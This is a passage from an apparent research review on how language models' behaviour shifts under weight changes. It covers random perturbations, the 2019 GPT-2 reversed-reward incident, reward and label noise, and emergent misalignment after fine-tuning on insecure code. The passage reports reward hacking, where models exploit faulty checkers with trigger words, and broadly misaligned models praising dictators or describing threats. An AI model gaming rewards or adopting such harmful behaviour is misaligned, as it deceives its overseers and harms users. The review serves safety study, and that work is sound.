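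Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, also found that the effect of a weight change on refusal depends on its direction. They defined an alignment direction as the weights of a chat model minus those of its base model. Llama 2 stayed safe over a wide range along this direction but quickly became unsafe along the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. They measured a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 between the harmful directions and the alignment direction, and about 0.008 between random directions and the alignment direction. Both kinds of direction are therefore almost at right angles to it, yet random steps do little harm, so the paper's conclusion that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous in general is too broad.

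### A guarantee for every direction

Tolerance of random noise implies some protection in the worst-case direction, but only for the average score of many noisy copies of a model, not for the model itself. Suppose each copy has independent noise of size σ in every weight. If the original weights shift by a total distance much less than σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift overlap almost completely, so their average scores must be similar. This holds for a shift in any direction and a model of any size.

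Chen and colleagues use an existing theorem that makes this precise. If the noisy copies score p on average before the shift, then after a shift of length s they score at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Qwen2.5-7B they take σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9 for refusal. The guaranteed score is then 83% after a shift of 0.001, 61% after 0.003 and only 2% after 0.01. Every fine-tuning run in the table above moved the weights further than that. Most runs do much less damage than the guarantee allows, because they do not follow the worst direction.

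### Local volume

Another way to describe the weights around a trained network is to measure the size of the region where its behaviour stays nearly the same. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls this the local volume and measures it as the probability that random weights, drawn from the distribution used to start training, land inside that region. The local loss volume covers weights with a low loss on a dataset, while the stricter local KL volume covers only weights that give nearly the same output probabilities as the trained network. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, for example, the paper limits the KL divergence to 0.01.

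To estimate the volume, researchers pick random directions, measure how far the network can move along each before reaching the limit, and combine the distances. In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of distance. With a million weights, a direction that allows a step 0.1% longer than another therefore counts for 1.001^1,000,000, or about 10^434, times as much. The directions that allow the longest steps determine almost the whole volume, and the worst-case direction has practically no influence on it, so a network could have an enormous local volume and still fail after a tiny step in that direction.

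Researchers at EleutherAI tested whether local volume could expose hidden misbehaviour. They expected that a model following a complicated strategy might change more under small weight changes. They compared well-behaved models with models that other researchers had trained to be misaligned. Strong random noise in the models' internal signals affected the misaligned models more than the well-behaved ones. Random noise in the weights affected the misaligned models slightly less, and it separated the two groups poorly.

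Local volume also failed to detect unusual inputs. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best other method scored 0.76. EleutherAI stopped pursuing the idea. Sensitivity to random weight changes therefore seems a poor indicator of whether a model is misaligned.

### Random changes that improve a model

Some random changes to a model's weights make it better at a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried 1,000 random changes on each of a set of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, adding noise of 0.005 to every weight. The share of changes that raised a task's score by at least a given margin grew with model size, for every margin they tried. On some tasks, most of the changes helped.

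The improvements were usually specific to one task. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story completion. A change that did well on one task often did badly on others, especially in larger models. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

The pretraining loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it can be flat around the trained weights even where the score for a single task has a slope. A small random change to the weights is then about as likely to raise that task's score as to lower it.

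In the programming results described earlier, noise of 0.005 roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's score. The tasks were different and the published curve follows a single random direction, but it is still surprising that the same noise level so often raised other scores.

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a training method. It makes up to 5,000 random changes to the weights, keeps the 50 changed models that score best on a small set of examples, and answers each new question by a vote among them. The results were competitive with standard reinforcement learning, but part of the gain was superficial. On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 points from correcting wrong answers.

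In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but found that they do not require specialists in weight space. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, OLMo-3-7B solved 66.6% of problems originally and 90.8% with the full method. Changing one component in the model's first block produced at least 85% of that gain.

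A further experiment left all the weights unchanged. Each member of the vote was the same model with a different set of random numbers added to its logits. These numbers stayed the same for every token and every question, so each member was consistently biased towards some tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random weight changes reached 74.7% with the same number of attempts.

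Across 15 combinations of models and reasoning tasks, the logit method was more accurate in 13 and within 0.6 points in the other two. It usually did worse on programming, stories and chemistry. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote also reached 77.7% on MATH-500, which suggests that much of the gain comes from voting over varied answers. Choosing the best members before voting mattered more for weaker models.

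Dufour and colleagues also measured how well the first-order approximation predicts the effect of random weight changes. For the cases in which noise changed the top-ranked token, they checked how often the approximation predicted the same change.

| Noise per weight | Changes that the approximation reproduces |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

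At 0.001, the level Dufour and colleagues used in their experiments, random weight changes act mostly like small, structured shifts in the logits. At 0.005, the level Gan and Isola used to measure the density of improvements, the linear approximation is largely inaccurate, so it cannot fully explain their measurement. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful specialists may exist near the trained weights, and show only that the gains from voting do not prove they exist. They tested language models with at most 7 billion weights.

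*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers an explanation for the random improvements. It reports that adding one fixed vector to the internal state after each layer, the same for every input, improved models on 17 tasks as much as a low-rank adapter did. The paper concludes that the model already has most of the necessary ability and needs only a shift of its internal state in the right direction. A random weight change may produce that shift by chance.

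The fixed vectors do not have to be very exact. Across nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format, at least 90% of the effect typically remained when the vectors were between 0.80 and 1.34 times as long as the trained ones, or were rotated by up to 34 degrees. Searches using random weight changes found improvements more often for behaviours that tolerated more variation, with the share of successful searches rising from 0% for the least tolerant quarter to 17% for the most tolerant.

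Their results also suggest that improvements may be less common than they first appear. On GSM8K, they kept the best 20 of 300 random changes and tested them on new questions. The search found real improvements in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes still helped on the new questions. Many of the others had probably scored well by luck.

### Single critical weights

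In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single well-chosen weight can ruin a language model with billions of weights. They called such weights "super weights" and found them by looking for unusually large spikes in the model's internal signals. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on five models, setting to zero the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. The last column of the table shows accuracy on easy science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

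| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

These steps are short. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so setting two weights to zero moves the parameters a distance of at most 1.2. Noise of 0.001 in every weight would move them 30 times as far. But each zeroed weight changes by 100% of its original value, much like the step in b that doubled the output of the two-weight network.

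The damage is so great because these few weights affect almost everything the model does. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, setting two weights to zero had practically no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights do not occur in all language models, but they chose these weights by size rather than by the spikes, and a large weight is not necessarily critical. Llama-3.1-8B is also closely related to Llama-3-8B, which did collapse. The collapse is well established for some model families, but these five models have not yet been tested by the original method.

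The experiment compares only the full value of a weight with zero, so it does not show whether performance collapses suddenly as the weight shrinks. Another test suggests that smaller changes can also be harmful. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. Direct training changed the highest-ranked weights by about 8% on average. A low-rank adapter changed them by only about 0.15% and improved the model, so ordinary fine-tuning may seldom change them enough to cause a collapse.

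## The reversed reward in the 2019 GPT-2 fine-tuning

In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI caused one of the best-known drastic changes in a language model's behaviour. The company was fine-tuning GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. The model instead learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the incident in a single paragraph, so parts of it are open to interpretation.

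### What happened

The GPT-2 model had 774 million weights. In the method the paper describes, paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive one. OpenAI told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. A second network, the reward model, was trained on their choices to score any continuation. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

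A routine reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty meant to keep the model close to the original GPT-2. The model then learned to write what the labellers liked least, in normal English. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that labellers should be able to stop a bad run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

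### Which signs flipped

For each continuation, training maximises

R = r − β·log(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives the continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled a continuation's probability, log(π/ρ) is 0.69, and with β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.35. The average of log(π/ρ) over the trained model's own outputs is the KL divergence KL(π‖ρ), hence the name "KL penalty". RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* still presents this as the canonical reward for language models.

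The penalty keeps the text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out in a simulated version of the task, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reward and the penalty can each have the right or wrong sign, so there are four possible objectives.

| Reward | KL penalty | Training maximises | Expected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Intended | r − β·log(π/ρ) | Fluent and positive |
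| Intended | Reversed | r + β·log(π/ρ) | Gibberish with a high score |
| Reversed | Intended | −r − β·log(π/ρ) | Fluent, of the kind labellers like least |
| Reversed | Reversed | −r + β·log(π/ρ) | Gibberish with a low score |

A reversed penalty rewards the model for writing what the original model would almost never write, which is mostly nonsense. In some runs, software adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target. When the divergence was too high, the software raised β by up to 2% at a time. With a reversed penalty, each increase would have pushed the model even further from the original.

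Only the third row fits the outcome, although the published account seems to describe the fourth. The likely explanation is that "reward" in that account means the whole of R. Reversing R gives −r + β·log(π/ρ), which leads to gibberish, and Ziegler and colleagues do write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. That remark would make little sense if they meant r alone, because the penalty would still be working. Reversing the penalty inside R as well gives

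−(r + β·log(π/ρ)) = −r − β·log(π/ρ).

The penalty's sign has flipped twice and is back to normal, while the reward's sign has flipped once. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, an educational video scripted mainly by Jai, gives the same reconstruction and suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign. It also notes that OpenAI never published the exact details. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), adds only that the model preserved natural language, which also suggests that the penalty was working.

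### Where a reversed reward leads

Multiplying the reward r by a number s lets the objective change gradually between the intended one (s = 1) and the reversed one (s = −1). Training then maximises the average of s·r − β·log(π/ρ).

At the maximum, this quantity has the same value, c, for every continuation. If it were higher for one of them, moving a little probability there would raise the average. Setting s·r − β·log(π/ρ) = c and solving for π gives

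π = ρ·exp(s·r/β)/Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues give this formula for s = 1. The best possible model takes the original probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends exponentially on the reward.

Suppose a passage has only three possible continuations: a cheerful one with a reward of 1, a neutral one with a reward of 0, and an explicit one with a reward of −3. The original model gives them probabilities of 30%, 69% and 1%. With β = 0.5, the best model for each value of s is as follows.

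| s | Cheerful | Neutral | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| −1 | 1% | 14% | 85% |

Explicit continuations gradually go from rare to usual as s changes. Even where the curve is steepest, changing s by 0.01 changes their share by only about 1.5 percentage points.

A weaker penalty makes the curve steeper, because s and β enter the formula only as the ratio s/β. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. At that value, s = −0.06 would have the same effect as a full reversal at β = 0.5. With a weak penalty, a slightly negative s is therefore enough to produce the worst continuation.

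The KL penalty could keep GPT-2 fluent while still allowing it to become obscene. If the original model writes some kind of text with probability q, a model that writes only that kind, with the same relative preferences among such texts, has a divergence of log(1/q) from the original. For text that appears once in a thousand continuations, the divergence is 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The target in the main sentiment runs was 10 nats, enough for a complete switch to text that appears once in 22,000 continuations.

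The formula describes the best possible model, which training doesn't reach in practice. In tests on a smaller GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap between the trained model and the best possible one after 2 million continuations, the number they used in their main experiments.

### A small edit and a long training run

The edit that reversed the reward was tiny, but it affected every training step that followed. At the paper's standard settings, a run generated 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024 and used each batch for four updates, or about 7,800 updates in all. People nevertheless cite the incident as proof that a tiny change can reverse a model's behaviour.

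Ziegler and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved. The distance may have been short, as Shiromani found for reinforcement learning in recent models. A short distance would show that behaviour changes sharply in the direction training took, but not that an arbitrary change of the same length would have a similar effect.

There is also no published record of how the model behaved partway through training. The paper's remark that it learned "quickly" is compatible with a smooth increase in explicit text over hundreds of updates. The incident therefore bears on the altered objective, one of the three questions set out at the beginning. It is evidence that the result of training is sensitive to what training rewards, but it provides little evidence about how two networks with nearby weights compare.

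Arguably, this is the sensitivity that matters in practice, because developers make mistakes in code, labels and instructions, and training turns those mistakes into weight changes, whereas nobody adds random noise to a model's weights by accident. In a forum discussion of the incident, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant expects sign errors to happen again but also expects developers to notice and switch the system off, as OpenAI did. The participant had often reversed a sign by mistake when training systems from scratch, and the system usually learned nothing.

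GPT-2 was different because it could already write, so fine-tuning only had to select among things it could already do. This makes the reply stronger for today's models, since developers fine-tune nearly all of them after extensive pretraining.

The reply does not settle how large the change in the objective was. A sign flip changes very little text, but it reverses every preference the labellers expressed, which is about as large as a change of objective can be, so a fairer test of sensitivity would change the objective a little at a time.

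### Reversing some of the rewards

One way to do this is to flip the sign of a random fraction q of the rewards. The average reward is then (1 − q)·r + q·(−r) = (1 − 2q)·r, so s = 1 − 2q. Flipping a quarter of the rewards gives s = 0.5, flipping half gives s = 0, which leaves no signal on average, and flipping all of them gives s = −1, which reproduces the 2019 bug.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied this for programming tasks, where a program earns 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Their measure is

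J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that pass) − (share of right answers that fail),

which equals 1 − 2q when both shares are q. In their theory, which in its basic form has no KL penalty, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to J. With J = 0.5, training takes about twice as long but ends in the same place. If J is below zero, the model moves towards wrong answers until it gives nothing else.

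The theory therefore predicts a discontinuity at J = 0 only at the endpoint of an unlimited run. After a fixed number of steps, the result varies smoothly with J. This agrees with the formula for the best model, in which the relevant range of s narrows towards zero as β approaches zero. Rad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on Python problems. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

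Other experiments mostly show gradual losses until the signal is almost gone. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model improved from 5% to 76% on a mathematics benchmark with correct rewards, and still reached 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. At 50% it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with random errors at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

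*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately. The best score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%. Almost all of these scores come from single runs, and reporting only the best score from each run would hide any later collapse.

### Flipping preference labels

Flipped preference labels are closer to the GPT-2 case, because the reward in that case came from people's choices between texts. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-weight model, almost exactly the size of GPT-2, to summarise posts and answer users. They flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels and counted how often a large reward model scored the new model's text above the original model's.

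When less than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model still beat the original with 45% of labels flipped, but did slightly worse than the original at 50%. Strengthening the KL penalty generally did not help.

A threshold probably accounts for part of the steep drop in win rate. If a fraction q of the labels is flipped, a model that fits the labels exactly gives the better of two texts a probability of 1 − q, which corresponds to a logit margin of log((1 − q)/q). This margin falls from 2.20 to 0.85 as q rises from 10% to 30%, but only from 0.41 to 0 as q rises from 40% to 50%. The win rate nevertheless drops more in the second interval. It scores each comparison as pass or fail, so it doesn't show most of the early loss in margin.

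Reward models follow this pattern. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), their accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of labels were flipped, but their confidence drifted towards 50% as the noise increased. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones, which is a milder change than flipping them because some arbitrary labels are right by chance. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 76% with half replaced. With all of them replaced, it was 53%, which is close to guessing.

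A reward model trained on noisy labels can still harm the model later trained with it. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on a clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for one trained on a noisy reward model. The model trained on the noisy reward model gave worse answers late in training and moved further from the original model. Reinforcement learning searches for text that scores well, and it can find text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

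The effect of flipped labels also depends on the training method. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a version of DPO that gives suspicious labels less weight. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its models won 53% to 55% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. By contrast, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO deteriorated rapidly when the chance of a flip depended on the texts. Some flips can help. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) deliberately flip AI-generated labels that strongly conflict with a reward model's scores, because those labels are probably wrong.

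### Small errors that a model can exploit

The share of wrong rewards is a poor measure of how much an objective has changed. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a faulty checker accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing "python" earned the reward more reliably than solving the problem. When the trigger was instead "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

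In another case they cite, a language model acting as judge gave credit to empty phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After training, 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Random errors largely cancel out over many updates, but an error tied to a feature of the text pushes the model in the same direction every time. The 2019 bug was systematic because every update favoured whatever the labellers disliked. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

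### Complete reversals under controlled conditions

Researchers have also deliberately reversed objectives in full. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed rapidly with inverted ones. Random rewards gave unstable results and little or no improvement.

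*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) describes a closer match to the GPT-2 incident. Paul used DPO to train low-rank adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama chat model on 200 pairs of answers with the preferences inverted, so that the model learned to prefer the more harmful answer. DPO also keeps the model close to the original, as the working penalty did in 2019. Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests.

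The models with inverted preferences complied with 27% of them on average, compared with 11% for models fine-tuned on the good answers. Compliance rose with the length of training, from 50 steps upwards, and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The change for the worse was substantial, but it was gradual and far from complete, whereas GPT-2 ended up writing only explicit text. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that the DPO models learned from a small, fixed set of answers, while GPT-2 kept generating new text and being rewarded for the worst of it.

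Paul also trained models on inverted preferences about helpfulness instead of harmlessness, with all other settings the same. These models complied with only 15% of the harmful requests. At equal numbers of steps, the two kinds of training changed the weights by the same amount, but the changes differed in direction and in how they were spread across directions. Measuring only the size of the change could not have shown which model had become more dangerous.

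## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

The 2019 bug directly rewarded GPT-2 for the text labellers liked least. A model can also become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on one narrow task, even though the training data contains nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a model trained this way starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

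### The finding and its controls

Betley and colleagues repeated the training with two other datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither had the same effect. The second control is more informative because the model learns to write the same code as in the original training, and only the apparent intention behind it differs.

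The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores the answers, with the cut-off of 30 out of 100 described earlier. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers to these questions were misaligned. They had picked the eight questions because the answers were striking, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

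Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and confirmed the effect, but found it weaker. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The average alignment score fell from 98 to 66 on a question asking the model for its wish, but only from 93.5 to 91.4 on a question about a tiresome husband.

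The model still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on the same refusal test either. Emergent misalignment mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions, so a developer who checks only refusals after fine-tuning could miss it.

### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, separately on secure and insecure code. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and had a judge rate the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

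The paper counts a model as emergently misaligned if it scores significantly lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning might do. The table shows the difference in average score for the five models that met this standard in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
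| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. The correlation between model size and severity was 0.67 when GPT-4o was included, using an outside estimate of its size. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that the two largest effects could account for much of this correlation, because there were only 13 models and few were large.

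The count of 2 in 12 also depends on the statistical test. Qwen3-235B's difference of 1.02 points counted, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's larger difference of 1.34 points did not, presumably because the DeepSeek model's scores varied more. A third run or a longer test could change the result for some of these models.

Changing the training data affected the scores more than changing the test did. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models scored significantly lower. This dataset is closer to the test, which includes sentences about human safety, so part of the drop may reflect what the models were directly taught rather than broad misalignment.

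Smaller models also become misaligned when the data is bad advice. Nadaf measured a misalignment rate of 27.7% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion weights, after fine-tuning on such advice. The rate was only 1.8% to 5.2% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. The control that defines the phenomenon therefore failed at this size, because the harmless framing produced at least as much misalignment as the harmful one.

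*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the most upvoted ones also caused some. Studies that compare a fine-tuned model only with the original will therefore overstate how much of the change comes from bad content.

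### How suddenly it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints in each 40-step run. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the insecure-code model scored about as well as its secure counterpart until step 8, and then its alignment fell sharply. By step 8 it had learned 93% of the coding task. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, by which point the models had learned an average of 93% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training too long, and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early.

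"Safe" here means that the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant. A safe checkpoint can still differ by more than a point, as the table above shows, so misalignment may have begun to grow before the last safe checkpoint. The checkpoints are also about a tenth of the run apart, so a fall that takes several steps can look abrupt. The onset varied even between runs of the same model. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

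Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical or mathematical answers and tested it more frequently, every two steps, over at least 210 checkpoints. Their judge assigned probabilities to malice scores from 0 to 100, and they used the probability-weighted average, without a cut-off.

Models fine-tuned on medical data began giving malicious answers at steps 14 to 16, 3% to 4% of the way through training. By step 20, the malice score was 31 with mildly flawed data and 47 with strongly flawed data, so most of the rise took about six steps, or roughly 1% of the run. With mathematical data, the first traces of malice appeared at steps 160 to 186, and the score stayed below 1.

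This is the best evidence for a rapid change, although it comes from one small model. The model made up facts from step 2 onwards, which was a warning sign. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* describes the process as gradual with detectable precursors, which fairly describes the sequence but understates how steeply malice rose.

Zhang and colleagues plotted misalignment against training loss instead of steps. They tested models with up to 32 billion weights and measured misalignment with average harmlessness scores, again without a cut-off. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. In a few cases the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off.

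They also looked for a way to train a model on the narrow task without causing the broad harm. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. With more than 200 test questions, the largest advantage in alignment score was between 1.5 and 4 points out of 100. Whatever the schedule, the final loss largely determined how misaligned the model was.

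This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found almost no correlation between alignment and progress on the coding task. But most of their models never became misaligned, so there was little variation in alignment to correlate with progress. Their measure of progress also reaches its maximum once the model reliably writes insecure code, while the loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident.

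A logarithmic relation between loss and misalignment can then produce a late onset by itself. A drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 adds 7% as much misalignment as halving the loss does, while an equal drop from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 32% as much. Zhang and colleagues' plots use final losses, so they mostly compare finished runs. Plotting misalignment against loss for the DeepSeek checkpoints would show whether the same relation holds within a run.

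### A smooth curve that looks sudden

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that also predicts that safety declines slowly at first during fine-tuning, then quickly. It starts from the observation that alignment seems to depend on a few steep directions in weight space. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task should at first move the weights at right angles to those directions, but the loss of the new task is curved, so the path bends during training.

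Suppose that the speed along a sensitive direction is zero at the start and grows at a constant rate γ. After a time t, the weights have moved by ½γt² in that direction. By the earlier formula for a step along a direction with curvature λ, the damage is

½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If this held for a whole run, the damage would reach 0.2% of its final level after a fifth of the run, 6% after half and 41% after four-fifths. Someone watching a pass-or-fail score could easily report a sudden collapse near the end.

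The fourth-power law applies only to early training, and it assumes that the aligned model is already at the best point for every aligned behaviour. It fits the DeepSeek-V3.1 run, in which the fall began a fifth of the way through, less well than the runs in which misalignment appeared late. Nadaf's measurements of the first training step also make the assumption of a right-angled start doubtful for emergent misalignment.

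### The first training step

Nadaf used a continuous measure of misalignment. For each test question, Nadaf fixed one harmful and one harmless answer of similar length and calculated

M = log p(harmful answer) − log p(harmless answer).

When M rises, the model has shifted towards the harmful answer, even if it would not yet write that answer. Because M is a smooth function of the weights, its gradient gives the direction of small weight change that raises M fastest. The cosine similarity between this gradient and a training step measures how directly the step moves the model towards misalignment.

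| Weight change | Cosine with the gradient of M |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| First step on insecure code, scrambled so that answers no longer fit the requests | 0.0316 |

The first fine-tuning steps on insecure code and on ordinary chat both point towards misalignment thousands of times more directly than a random step, and the step on chat does so slightly more than the step on code. Most of the effect therefore comes from something that all real text has in common, which Nadaf has not identified.

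The intention behind the code added slightly to the rise in M, even before the model had learned anything about insecure code. The step on insecure code raised M about 7% more than the step on the same code with the educational framing, and the rise was larger in 69% of the 75 groups of questions.

The first step also predicted later changes in M. Across question groups, the predicted rise in M correlated with the actual rise (0.77 to 0.80) at every checkpoint from step 20 to step 375. If behaviour changed through unpredictable jumps, the initial slope would be a poor predictor of M hundreds of steps later. However, M also rose with the educational code, so the prediction mostly reflects on which questions M changes easily under any training.

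The training path curved. The total weight changes in three published misaligned models pointed towards misalignment five to seven times less directly than the first step of training on insecure code did. Extrapolating from that first step would therefore give the wrong distance, though it ranks the questions fairly well.

Reddy and colleagues studied two models that were already misaligned, comparing the gradient of each training example with the gradients of the models' own harmful answers. In randomly chosen pairs of one insecure and one secure code example, the insecure example had the more similar gradient 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. Learning insecure code and learning to give harmful answers therefore change the weights in related directions, though the relation is weak in the Qwen model.

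### A direction that already existed

Nadaf's explanation is that narrow fine-tuning shifts the model's existing internal representation of what kind of person is writing. To find this representation, Nadaf ran the unmodified model on the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the writer as reckless and once with an instruction describing the writer as cautious. The difference between the model's internal states in the two runs gives a small set of directions. The directions for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

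Nadaf then added these directions to the internal state of the original model, without changing any weights. As their strength increased in four steps, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, then 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The increase is steep but graded, and part of the steepness may come from the cut-off at a score of 30.

By contrast, removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, so the procedure may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

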